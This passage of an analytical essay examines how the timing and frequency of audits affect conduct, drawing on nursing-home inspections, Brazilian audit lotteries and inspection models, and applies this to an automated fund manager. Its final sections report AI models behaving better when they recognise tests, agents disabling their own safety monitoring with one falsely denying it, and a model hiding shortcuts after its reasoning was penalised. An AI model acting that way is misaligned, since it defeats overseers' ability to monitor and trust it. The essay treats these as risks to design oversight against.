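Each agent in the trading experiment ran only once, so a second run might have produced different trades and a different ranking. The audit took place afterwards and none of them received its findings, so the results don't show whether feedback would improve later decisions. Agents that generate trades for past dates, like GPT-6 Sol, may have learned from their training data what happened to the shares, which makes their returns weaker evidence of skill. The same problem affects anyone who tries to avoid the 16-year wait by testing a language model on past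 markets.

### Frequent reports and short horizons

Accurate reports can still do harm if people react to them too early. A manager with an *R* of 0.5 will fall behind its benchmark in about 31% of years, 40% of quarters, 44% of months and 49% of trading days. A board that receives daily returns will see a bad result almost every other day. If it replaces managers after a few bad results, it will often dismiss good ones and give the rest an incentive to avoid investments that start slowly.

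Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, tested whether company managers respond to frequent reports in this way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had pushed its listed companies to report quarterly much earlier, and about 90% did so by the mid-1950s. The American Stock Exchange began to press for quarterly reports only in 1962.

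These differences in timing gave Kraft and colleagues a comparison group. They identified 545 cases in which a company had to start reporting more often, and matched each with a company of similar size, in the same broad industry, that already reported quarterly. They compared how investment in fixed assets, such as factories and equipment, changed in the two groups over the five years before and after the switch.

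Investment at the companies that had to report more often fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the others, or $15–19 million a year for a company with $1 billion of assets. The fall lasted at least five years.

The companies' sales growth and return on assets fell, whereas they should have become more productive if they had only stopped wasting money because investors were watching more closely. The drop in investment was concentrated in industries where projects take longer to pay off, and short-term assets such as inventories did not fall similarly. Both results fit the explanation that managers gave up good projects because investors might mistake a slow start for a bad decision. The main weakness is the assumption that the two groups' investment, which moved together before the change, would have continued to do so without it, which nobody can observe.

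European evidence points the other way. A study of the interim statements that the European Union began to require under a 2004 directive found no fall in investment. Kraft and colleagues argue that this was a weaker test, because 94% of the British companies newly subject to the rule published statements without quarterly sales and earnings figures. Stout's *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal* reports that investment did not rise significantly after Britain dropped the requirement in 2014. But fewer than 10% of companies stopped issuing quarterly reports, so this is weak evidence about how stopping affects investment.

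Investors doubt that reporting frequency has much effect on long-term decisions. In a survey by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 85% of respondents said that managers' incentives and pay influenced such decisions significantly more than a 90-day change in reporting. Investors benefit from frequent reports, so they may understate any harm they do.

The dispute has become more practical since May 2026, when the SEC proposed letting American companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), written by academics and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, supports making the change optional. CCMR (2026), a research committee on capital markets, reviewed the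 literature and found the potential benefits unclear. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), by a group of Wharton professors in Knowledge at Wharton, concludes that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Kraft and colleagues' results are decent evidence that more frequent reporting reduced long-term investment in mid-century America, but that setting differs greatly from an automated fund. Their explanation requires a manager who cares about the next report, perhaps because of pay or fear of dismissal, and neither applies to software. Its engineers could still give it a short horizon by retraining it every quarter on the latest quarter's returns, or by reversing any strategy that lost money for a month.

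A fund could reduce this risk by reporting breaches of its limits immediately but reporting returns only over periods of several years. Its owners might reasonably object to waiting for figures the fund already has.

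## Fixed, random and constant inspection

Software can cheaply test every trade the example fund makes. A thorough inspection, in which people examine the manager's code, controls and reasoning, is too expensive to run constantly, so the auditor has to choose when to do one. If the dates are fixed, everyone at the fund can prepare. Random dates make preparation harder but leave some long gaps between inspections.

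### What nursing homes do between inspections

American nursing homes provide unusually good evidence on how the inspection schedule affects conduct. State inspectors arrive unannounced, about once a year on average and at least every 15 months. But 74% of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one, so a home inspected in January can be fairly sure that inspectors won't return until the autumn.

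Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, examined how homes use that knowledge. They combined inspection records from 2006–2019, patient records from 2013–2019 and daily payroll data from 2017–2019. They built a weekly index of each home's effort from staffing hours and the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs.

Effort follows a U shape between inspections. It jumps in the week of an inspection, stays somewhat raised for about 20 weeks while inspectors may return to check on corrections, then falls and stays low. From around week 35, the chance of a new inspection climbs steeply, and effort rises with it. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same curve. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

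To check whether homes had healthier patients at some points in the inspection cycle than at others, Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from information available before admission. The predictions barely changed over the cycle. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also increased their effort sooner, which suggests that they were responding to the risk of inspection.

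Gandhi and colleagues then fitted a model to these data and simulated other schedules with the same number of inspections. They measured how much the regulator knows about current quality on a scale from 0% (no inspections) to 100% (perfect knowledge).

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
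| Fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |

Unpredictable timing would save 92 more lives a year than the current system, about as many as 10% more inspections would. In the data, effort rises quickly as the risk of inspection starts to grow, then levels off, so a modest risk every week produces more effort in total than a high risk in a few weeks. Inspecting 25% more often would save another 226 lives with the current timing and about 247 with unpredictable timing.

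The U-shaped pattern is strong evidence that predictable timing affects care. The gain of 92 lives is less certain because it comes from a simulation. Its confidence interval, 88 to 96, covers only the statistical error in the model's parameters. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), put the gain at about 12% of 850.6 lives, or roughly 102, which is outside that interval.

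### When surprise is worth having

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) present a general model of the choice in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. A regulator oversees a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm privately chooses how much effort to make, and effort makes high quality more likely but never certain. Customers can't observe quality, so the firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the probability people assign to its quality being high. An inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the true quality to everyone. There are no fines, so a bad result harms the firm only through its reputation.

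In one application, which is close to investment management, a head office divides capital among managers who like large budgets and gives more to those with better reputations. A pension board does much the same when it splits its money between several investment firms.

The firm makes an effort only if the expected benefit covers the cost, *k* per unit of effort. Suppose the firm's yearly income equals its reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit then has three parts:

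- Chance events give quality a fresh start at a rate of λ per year, and effort at that moment raises the chance that it comes out high. One unit of effort over a short time *dt* therefore raises the chance of high quality by λ*dt*.
- The improvement has to last until the next inspection, a time τ away. It does so with probability e^(−λτ). The firm also discounts later income at a rate *r*, so the improvement is worth e^(−(*r*+λ)τ) of its full value.
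- An inspection that finds high quality instead of low raises the firm's reputation by a full point. The advantage fades at the rate λ, because quality may have changed since, and the firm discounts it at the rate *r*. Its total value is 1/(*r* + λ).

Multiplying the three parts and comparing the result with the cost, *k dt*, gives

λ/(*r* + λ) × E[e^(−(*r*+λ)τ)] ≥ *k*,

where E is the average over the possible dates of the next inspection. The condition has to hold at every moment, including the day after an inspection. Varas and colleagues write it as E[e^(−(*r*+λ)τ)] ≥ *q*, with *q* = *k*(*r* + λ)/λ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

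Constant inspection makes τ zero and the average equal to 1, so the condition becomes *k* ≤ λ/(*r* + λ). If effort costs more than that, the firm will not make it, however often it is inspected. The quantity *q* is the cost of effort as a fraction of this maximum.

This example uses *r* + λ = 1 per year and *q* = ½. With fixed dates, the firm has least reason to work just after an inspection, when the next one is a full interval *T* away. The condition requires e^(−*T*) = ½, so *T* is 0.69 years and the regulator needs about 1.44 visits a year. With random visits at a constant rate of *m* a year, the average of e^(−*t*), where *t* is the time to the next visit, is *m*/(*m* + 1). This equals ½ when *m* = 1, so random inspection produces the same effort with one visit a year.

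Inspecting on fixed dates takes more visits than inspecting at random because it gives the firm more incentive than necessary for most of the time between visits. The left side of the rearranged condition is ½ just after a visit and rises to 1 just before the next. With random visits it stays at ½.

Random inspection reduces the number of visits by a larger proportion when effort is less burdensome. At *q* = 0.1, fixed inspection needs 0.43 visits a year and random inspection needs 0.11. At *q* = 0.9, they need 9.5 and 9.

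The required number of visits also grows with how fast quality changes. If quality changes about once a month, λ is about 12, and random inspection at *q* = ½ needs about 12 visits a year. An automated manager that rewrites its own code every day, with a real chance of getting better or worse each time, would need several hundred visits a year, which makes random inspection almost the same as constant inspection.

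### Why fixed dates find faults sooner

A regulator may also want to know a firm's quality in order to act on it. In the capital allocation example, the head office loses money by giving a large budget to a bad project or a small one to a good project.

Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality exactly. Uncertainty then grows quickly before levelling off. Suppose λ is 0.9 and quality is high half of the time in the long run. A regulator who has found high quality is still 99% sure of it a week later, but only 70% sure after a year and 53% after three years. A random visit in the first week would therefore reveal almost nothing new. If random visits average one a year, 14% of the gaps between them last longer than two years. Varas and colleagues prove that fixed dates are best when the regulator cares only about information.

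Random inspections double the average reporting delay, *D*, compared with fixed-date inspections of the same average frequency. Suppose the example fund's $100 million-a-day fault can start at any time and every inspection would find it. Yearly inspections on a fixed date would find it after six months on average, for an average loss of about $18 billion. Random inspections that average one a year would take a full year on average, because the expected wait for the next one is always a year, however long ago the last one was. The average loss would be $36.5 billion.

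Suppose a thorough inspection costs $2 million and the fund develops one such fault a year. With *n* evenly spaced inspections, the yearly cost is

$2 million × *n* + $18.25 billion / *n*.

With fixed dates, the total is lowest at about 96 inspections a year, or one every four days, when it comes to $382 million. The lowest total with random dates is $540 million, at about 135 inspections a year. This is consistent with another finding by Varas and colleagues, that fixed dates are best if inspections cost little compared with the value of the information.

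This calculation assumes that the fault is accidental. Surprise inspections can't deter an accidental software fault, and the fault won't disappear just because an auditor is due, so evenly spaced inspections are better for faults of this kind. Random inspections are useful against people who would cut corners between visits.

### Mixing the two

When the regulator wants both information and effort, the best policy can combine the two kinds of date. Varas and colleagues show that it then starts with a quiet period after each inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects with some probability. If no inspection takes place then, the next one comes at random, at a constant rate. With *r* + λ = 1 and *q* = ½, their formulas give these combinations, all of which just maintain full effort:

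| Quiet period | Chance of inspection when it ends | Average visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (fully random) | – | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 28% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 65% | 1.17 |
| 8.3 months (fully fixed) | 100% | 1.44 |

A three-month quiet period adds only 4% to the number of visits and removes those that would come too soon to be informative. The firm works during the quiet period because it knows the chance of inspection will jump when the period ends.

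The model assumes that the regulator can commit to a policy. A regulator with hundreds of firms can do this fairly easily by inspecting a set share of them every month. An auditor with a single fund has more difficulty because it could choose a convenient date and call it random. The auditor could instead draw the dates by lottery in advance and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. After the last inspection, it could release the list so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint. The list would also need some random text, so that nobody could find the dates by trying every combination.

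Two other assumptions fit a fund badly. The first is that there are no fines. Fines give people another reason to work, and Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to shift the best policy towards fixed dates. The second is that in the main model nothing is known about quality between inspections, whereas a fund produces prices and returns every day. In an extension with outside news, bad news often leads to more frequent inspections. An auditor could copy this by inspecting whenever the running total of overpayments triggers an alarm.

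The model also leaves out the burden of inspections on the firm, which take up staff time and can be unpleasant. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) cites research on newly hired factory workers in which closer monitoring raised performance but could also increase turnover. A fund that inspected its engineers constantly might lose some of them.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Gandhi and colleagues point out that economic theory has no single answer on whether inspections should be predictable, citing Varas and colleagues and a model by Ball and Knoepfle. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, a worker is paid until the project ends in a breakthrough, a breakdown, or dismissal after an inspection finds evidence of past shirking. Predictable inspections are cheapest when the work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, but random ones can be cheapest when it mainly prevents breakdowns.

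An entrepreneur who diverts investors' money instead of developing a product delays or prevents the breakthrough that would end the project, and so will probably still be there when a fixed inspection date arrives. Even a date several months away is therefore a serious threat. But a guard who neglects a nuclear plant may cause an accident and lose the job before a distant inspection. Only an inspection that could happen soon has much effect on the guard, and random timing makes one possible every day.

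The difference in cost can be large. Suppose shirking without inspections is worth twice as much to the worker as working. If honest work ends the project twice as fast as shirking (counting discounting in both rates), random inspections cost 50% more than fixed ones. If shirking ends it twice as fast as honest work, fixed inspections cost 21% more than random ones.

If shirking doesn't change the length of the project, and inspections are perfect, fixed and random inspection cost the same. This result differs from the figures of 1 and 1.44 visits because the models differ in how long evidence lasts. In the breakthrough model, evidence of shirking lasts until the next inspection. In the reputation model, a firm can shirk for months and still have high quality on the day of the visit. If evidence disappears soon after the worker returns to work, random inspection is best in the breakthrough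 model too, because a worker who knew the date could shirk until shortly before it.

In nursing homes, evidence disappears quickly. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that three quarters of the effort that counts towards an inspection result comes from the week of the inspection. A fund can make evidence last much longer by keeping a complete log that its staff can't alter. Improving its conduct in December doesn't remove a bad trade made in June from the log, so the auditor has less need for surprise inspections.

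With such a log, the auditor can randomly select decisions to examine instead of randomly timing visits. If a problem affects a tenth of each day's 1,440 decisions and the auditor draws 14 of the 1,440, the sample contains at least one affected decision on 77% of days. Nobody at the fund can know in advance which decisions the auditor will choose.

### Which description fits a fund manager?

A fund manager's work involves both innovation and breakdown prevention, but on the whole breakdown prevention describes it better. Looking for investments that nobody else has noticed resembles innovation. However, a manager who beats the benchmark usually keeps the mandate and often gets more money to invest, while a large loss or a serious breach of the mandate can end the job. Much of what a public fund asks of its manager is also preventive, such as staying within limits, controlling risk and paying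 fair prices.

This reasoning applies less well if careless work takes years to show. A manager who stops doing research and copies the benchmark may keep the job for a decade, since returns alone take that long to expose a lack of skill. Shirking then barely shortens the manager's time in the job, so the case for random inspection dates depends more on whether the manager could hide the evidence.

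For an automated manager, these arguments apply most clearly to the people around it, such as the engineers who can change its code and the executives who can change its limits. It makes sense to check their access and changes at random. Whether the software itself responds to the prospect of inspection is a separate question. Building a new version of the manager is closer to innovation, because the project ends when it succeeds. A fund could set fixed review dates for that work and not use the new version until it passes.

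### Holding back noisy results

In the reputation model, an inspection reveals quality exactly. Investment results are much noisier, and reporting them quickly can weaken incentives even if nobody misreads them.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) analyses partners who can't observe each other's work perfectly. It compares the effects of lowering the interest rate, shortening the period for which each partner's action is fixed, and shortening the delay before the partners receive accumulated information. These three changes are equivalent when partners can see each other's actions perfectly. Under imperfect observation, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less cooperation possible if the rate is already low.

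An example shows how a delay can help. Suppose a human manager could gain $1 million a month by cutting corners. Monthly results look bad half the time if the manager is careful and three quarters of the time if the manager cuts corners. If the board charged a $4 million penalty for each bad month, cutting corners would raise the expected monthly penalty by $1 million, exactly cancelling the gain. But a careful manager would still pay an average of $6 million a quarter.

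Suppose the board receives all three months' results at the end of the quarter and imposes a $16 million penalty only if all three are bad. A careful manager has a one in eight chance of paying, which costs $2 million a quarter on average. Cutting corners in one month raises the chance from 12.5% to 18.75%, which again adds $1 million to the expected penalty. Cutting corners in two or three months also leaves the manager worse off. The board gets the same deterrence, but a careful manager pays a third as much in undeserved penalties on average.

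The manager must not learn the results during the quarter. If it knew that a good January had ruled out a penalty, it could safely cut corners in February and March. This requirement is a serious obstacle in investment, because managers can calculate their own returns from market prices. An auditor can withhold only what the manager can't work out, such as the auditor's scores for the reasoning behind individual trades.

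The larger penalty might also be more than a manager could pay or a court would enforce. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-recursive dynamic incentives*, found that more outcomes become possible when a principal, such as a board, observes performance privately and judges it over longer periods, but that the gains are small when both sides are patient. Holding back a finding about an active fault would cost the example fund far more than any such gain.

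### Observing, judging and publishing at different speeds

An auditor doesn't have to judge a decision as soon as it has the record, or publish a judgment as soon as it makes one. The example fund could set a separate timetable for each of the three steps:

| Subject | When the auditor observes | When the auditor judges | When the auditor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate limits | Every order | At once | To the board at once, to the public after correction |
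| Prices paid | Every trade | When accumulated evidence raises an alarm | After investigating the alarm |
| Code and settings | Every change | At evenly spaced inspections, plus some random ones | After each inspection |
| Reasoning behind trades | Every decision | In random samples | Once a year |
| Investment skill | Every trading day | On a fixed date every several years | With that review |

The fixed date for judging skill protects the manager as well as the owners. If the board can call a review whenever it likes, it will probably do so after a bad quarter, when it is most likely to mistake bad luck for a lack of skill.

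Random sampling suits reviews of the reasoning behind trades because close reading takes time. It also gives the auditor a fair estimate of how common poor reasoning is, which examining only the trades that lost money would not.

Separate timetables give the auditor more discretion. An auditor who has seen a problem but doesn't have to report it until next year could soften the finding, or come under pressure to drop it. The fingerprint method helps here too. If the auditor publishes a fingerprint of each day's findings immediately and the findings later, anyone can check that the findings haven't changed in between.

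A fingerprint can't show whether a finding was urgent, so the fund's owners would need to decide in advance which findings the auditor must report immediately, with thresholds in dollars or percentages of the fund. If the auditor and the board decided case by case, both would already have reasons to conceal a fault when they chose whether to reveal it.

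## Whether the prospect of audit changes conduct

Random inspection dates are useful only if they improve conduct. Nursing homes behave better when an inspection is likely, but an audit of a fund's decisions may be unlikely in any one year and may come long after the decisions. The best evidence on whether people respond to such audits comes from local government.

### Brazil's audit lotteries

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each place, examining randomly chosen projects from the previous three to four years. In Urbano Santos, for example, auditors found that one school had gone a year without lunches, although the municipality had received the money for them. The CGU publishes its reports online and sends them to prosecutors,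 the federal police and the local courts.

The chance of an audit averages 1.3% in each lottery, but over a mayor's four-year term it adds up to between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used the lotteries to measure deterrence. Because some municipalities were drawn more than once, it could compare those audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited group. Audits of neighbouring municipalities also had an effect where local media could report them, with each additional audited neighbour reducing a municipality's corruption by 7.5%. Together, these effects were worth about 567,000 reais a year per municipality, out of average federal transfers of 15 million.

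Mayors seem to have been more worried about legal action than about losing votes. An audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%, and in the researchers' model, legal consequences account for 72% of the fall in corruption. They also found no evidence that mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better.

The 8% probably understates the programme's effect, because both groups faced the same audit lottery and the figure measures only what a past audit adds to that general threat. Another Brazilian experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig, comes closer to measuring the effect of the threat itself. According to Avis and colleagues, the CGU told 120 municipalities in 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Plenty of corruption remained,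 however, and in a sample of audit reports, officials had diverted 30% of the money that the auditors examined.

Past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored food. This is discouraging for the use of audits on automated managers, because most of their faults would probably be mistakes.

The Brazilian results also suggest that a late audit can deter if the penalty is heavy enough. Suppose an engineer at the example fund could take a $100,000 bribe to send trades to an expensive broker. An auditor has a 10% chance of discovering this four years later, and discovery would cost the engineer $2 million in fines and lost earnings. The expected penalty is $200,000, or about $165,000 today if the engineer discounts the future at 5% a year, which is still more than the bribe. Halving the delay would raise that figure to only $181,000, while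 doubling the chance of detection would raise it to about $330,000. Delay matters much more to someone desperate for money. At a discount rate of 50% a year, the expected penalty is worth only about $40,000 today, so the engineer would take the bribe.

Penalties that frighten the person in charge may have little effect on the staff. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied how Brazil's audits affected municipal bureaucrats. The only short-run improvement they found was in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this limited effect surprising because the same audits remove corrupt politicians and the law sets severe sanctions for corrupt bureaucrats.

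### Audits before elections in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities since the 1950s and published the findings, some shortly before an election and others after it. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose audit reports came out in time for voters to use them.

The improvement didn't last. Corruption in these municipalities was no lower in later audits, even though their mayors won re-election more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that timely audits help voters choose politicians who respond to scrutiny but remain corruptible. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors, unlike Puerto Rican ones, can't anticipate their audits, which may help explain why the effect of a past audit lasted longer in Brazil.

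The closest thing a fund has to an election is the date when its board renews a contract or pays a bonus. If the example fund pays its executives' bonuses in January and receives the audit opinion in April, they are paid before the auditor reports. The fund could hold back part of each bonus until that year's audit is complete, and recover the rest if a later performance audit finds serious misconduct.

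### Experiments on continuous auditing

There is little experimental evidence that constant auditing deters people far more than a 1.3% chance of an audit, although it should if they respond to odds that low. One of the most relevant papers is unusable.

*Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008), which its journal retracted in 2015, reported an experiment with 72 experienced corporate managers. Under continuous monitoring, managers with short-term incentives supposedly manipulated earnings less, but managers also became less willing to continue risky projects that were still worth pursuing. The American Accounting Association had investigated Hunton's work by the time of the retraction, and it retracted 25 of his articles over what his university called a "pattern of misconduct", according to Accounting Today's *American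 Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*. The university's investigators found summary spreadsheets but nothing they could reasonably describe as original data. The association found no evidence that his co-authors knew about the misconduct. Retraction Watch also lists a 2010 follow-up on continuous monitoring among the retractions.

The results of both papers should therefore not count as evidence for or against the idea that close monitoring discourages good long-term projects. The idea could still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the study of American companies that had to report more often.

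*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and varied whether they checked the work and how harshly they penalised mistakes. Monitoring improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalties were. About 10% of the students stole coins, and monitoring made no difference to that. If an auditor scores only the prices a fund's traders pay, the traders might likewise get better prices but keep worse records.

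Continuous auditing may also deter less than periodic auditing when the tests are unlikely to detect fraud. In *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, Gonzalez (2012) ran experiments in which participants had repeated opportunities to profit from fraud. Continuous auditing reduced their perceived opportunity for fraud more than periodic auditing did when the chance of detection was high, but less when it was low. However, how often participants committed fraud did not differ correspondingly. Gonzalez suggests this may be because the neutral wording of the instructions made fraud easy to rationalise.

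Perceptions may differ because frequent tests give people more chances to learn how weak the tests are. Suppose a trader thinks it equally likely that a test catches half of all frauds or only 5% of them. If the trader gets away with five small frauds in a row, the odds shift to about 25 to 1 that the test catches only 5%. This takes a week with daily tests and five years with annual ones.

Gonzalez and his thesis supervisor later published *Continuous auditing's effectiveness as a fraud deterrent* (Gonzalez and Hoffman, 2018). *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* (Barr-Pulliam, 2019) summarises their experiments as showing that managers became more inclined to commit fraud in areas where the system was a weak deterrent. That goes further than the thesis, which found a change in perceptions but not in conduct. In a related experiment, fraud was lowest when a computer found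 the discrepancy and a person raised it face to face. A fund could easily copy this by having an auditor visit the engineer responsible for an alarm instead of sending an automatic email.

In Barr-Pulliam's own experiment, 188 practising internal auditors read about a divisional vice president who would miss a bonus unless he adjusted the division's figures. In some versions the company audited the division continuously, and in others once every three years. The auditors also learned whether their department kept its audit work separate from consulting work for management. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely the vice president was to manipulate the figures, and said whether they would report it if they found out.

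| Audit department | Audit frequency | Expected manipulation (1–10) | Auditors who would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | Continuous | 5.32 | 73% |
| Separate roles | Every three years | 7.17 | 67% |
| Combined roles | Continuous | 6.38 | 66% |
| Combined roles | Every three years | 7.53 | 48% |

Continuous auditing lowered the average rating from 7.35 to 5.85. The effect is large, but the ratings reflect what auditors expect a manager to do, and auditors have professional reasons to believe that audits work. Continuous auditing had no statistically significant overall effect on whether the auditors would report the manipulation. It made them more likely to report a cut in advertising made to reach the bonus, but not a change to an accounting estimate.

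### Three routes to an automated manager

A late audit finding could affect an automated manager's future conduct in three ways. The fund could penalise the people and firms responsible for the software. It could retrain the manager, narrow its authority or replace it. Or the manager might act differently because it expects an audit. Only the third requires the software to respond to the prospect of an audit.

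### Penalties for people and firms

The Brazilian evidence applies fairly directly to a fund's executives and engineers, who, like mayors, have careers to lose. But it shows no effect on mismanagement, which is a reason to doubt that penalties would make a supplier's software much more reliable.

Suppliers may also be too small to pay for the damage. Suppose a supplier has $2 billion in assets, and its software has a 10% chance each year of developing the example fund's $36.5 billion fault. The fund's expected loss is $3.65 billion a year, but the supplier's is only $200 million because it can lose no more than its assets. A safeguard that prevented the fault for $300 million a year would be worth buying for the fund but not for the supplier. The fund would have to require it in the contract, and probably pay for it.

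It can also be hard to decide whom to penalise. A mayor answers for a whole municipality, but an automated manager may combine an AI company's model, a supplier's code, a vendor's prices and a board's instructions. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 20 of a research agent's failures by who would have to fix them. The agent answers questions about companies from their financial filings and does not trade. Thirteen of the failures were problems with the agent's instructions, three with its tools and four with the underlying model.

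Four other AI models then read the records of the same failures without knowing this classification. They nearly always identified the same fault, but in 66 of 80 judgements they blamed the agent's underlying model. Both answers are defensible, because a model that ignores an instruction has made an error even if clearer instructions would have prevented it. A fund that waits until after a $36.5 billion loss to choose a definition will probably end up in court, so it would do better to put one in its contracts, with the names of the people responsible for each part.

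### Retraining, narrower authority and replacement

Changing an automated manager in response to an audit finding can improve its conduct even if the software has no concept of an audit. The main difficulty is that the finding may apply to a version that no longer exists.

Suppose engineers or other agents change the relevant part of the manager at random times, once a month on average. The chance that a version is still running after *t* months is e^(−*t*). After 10 months, the average delay of the annual audit in the earlier example, this chance is about 1 in 22,000. If the changes come once a year on average, it is 43%. Even with monthly changes, a faulty version has a 95% chance of still being in use when a test detects the fault after 1.6 days.

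An old finding can still be useful, because faults often survive a rewrite. If the fund has archived the old version and its inputs, the auditor can give both versions the same inputs and see whether the new one makes the same mistake. One run of each isn't enough, because a fault that remains in the new version may not appear in a single run. Galeone and colleagues ran their agent unchanged seven times on 18 questions with 149 marking criteria, and it met between 105 and 123 of the criteria, depending on the run. It read the wrong year's filing for Amazon in six of the seven runs, and it made the same kind of mistake with three other companies in some runs but not others.

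The seven scores have a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. An auditor would need about 16 runs of each version to have an even chance of detecting a three-point improvement at a *t* of 2. At the agent's average of about $32 a run, all 32 runs would cost roughly $1,000, far less than a fault that costs $100 million a day. The auditor could make this comparison only if the fund had kept the old version.

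A correction may also work only on the cases the auditor examined. Galeone and colleagues used a program that read records of the agent's failures and proposed one change at a time. When they set it to improve accuracy, it added two paragraphs to the agent's instructions, and the score on the 18 questions rose by 14 points. On nine new questions the gain was 1.5 points, well within the range of chance. The program did better at reducing costs. It mainly moved document searches to a cheaper model, which cut the bill on the new questions by 66% with no clear change in accuracy. This is a case study of one agent and nine new questions, but it gives auditors good reason to test every correction on cases its designers have not seen.

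The example fund can narrow the manager's authority without understanding the fault. If it halves the amount the manager may trade each day, it roughly halves the cost of overpaying on every trade, whichever version is running, but it may also halve the gains from good trades. Replacing the manager removes that manager's faults, but the replacement starts without a track record. Replacing only the model would have remedied four of the research agent's 20 failures, by the researchers' classification. If the fault is costing money now, the fund first has to stop the manager from trading, which is a separate problem from improving it.

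### Does the software respond to being watched?

An automated manager can be deterred by the prospect of an audit only if it has some information that audits take place and its training has made its actions depend on that information. It does not need to feel fear. Language models already meet both conditions to some extent, because they can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do.

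In *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Anthropic reported that the model recognised many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. The research agent ran on this model. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert rule-breaking in their models, and that lack of awareness increased it.

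Staged tests can understate how often an automated manager breaks rules if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a manager breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary decisions but only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. Staged tests would show a rate of 1.4%, less than a third of the true one. Sampling real trades avoids much of this problem because the auditor measures past conduct, and there is no artificial scenario for the manager to recognise.

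A fund could try to use the same tendency by stating in the manager's instructions that auditors review every trade. It could test this by including the statement for a random half of the manager's decisions. Two days of decisions would probably be enough to detect a fall in breaches from 5% to 3%, assuming the decisions were independent. The fund would have to repeat the experiment after every major change to the model, and a positive result would show only that the statement reduced the breaches the auditor could detect.

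The behavior of OpenAI's agents suggests that monitoring isn't a reliable deterrent. In October 2026, the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show that an agent can treat monitoring as another part of the system to change while carrying out a task, which is one more reason to deny the manager access to the auditor's tools.

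### The danger of training on audit findings

A fund could use audit findings to train its automated manager, penalising it for each fault the auditor finds and repeating this until the findings stop. This could teach the manager either to avoid faults or to make them harder to find, since both would improve its score.

Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

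The same thing could happen with an audit of the reasoning behind trades. If the auditor marks down every report that ignores an important fact, and the fund trains the manager on those marks, the manager may learn to mention such facts without letting them affect its trades. Training on prices paid is safer, because the broker's records and outside market prices don't depend on how the manager explains itself. This could still fail if the manager learned to trade only when the auditor's price source was slow to update.

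An auditor can guard against this by keeping some checks secret. Suppose it has 100 checks and gives the fund the results of only 50 for use in training. If the manager's failure rate then falls from 70% to 20% on those 50 but only to 65% on the others, most of the improvement is specific to the known checks. Galeone and colleagues followed a similar principle with their nine test questions: they wrote the rules for judging results in advance, used the questions twice, and then closed the set. An auditor of a live fund would need new secret checks each year, because every result it releases reveals something about the checks to the fund's engineers.

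If a secret check reveals an active fault, the auditor should disclose the fault at once, even though the check will no longer be secret. The fund can then fix the cause, such as a faulty price feed, without training the automated manager on the auditor's score.

### Following a mandate without a threat

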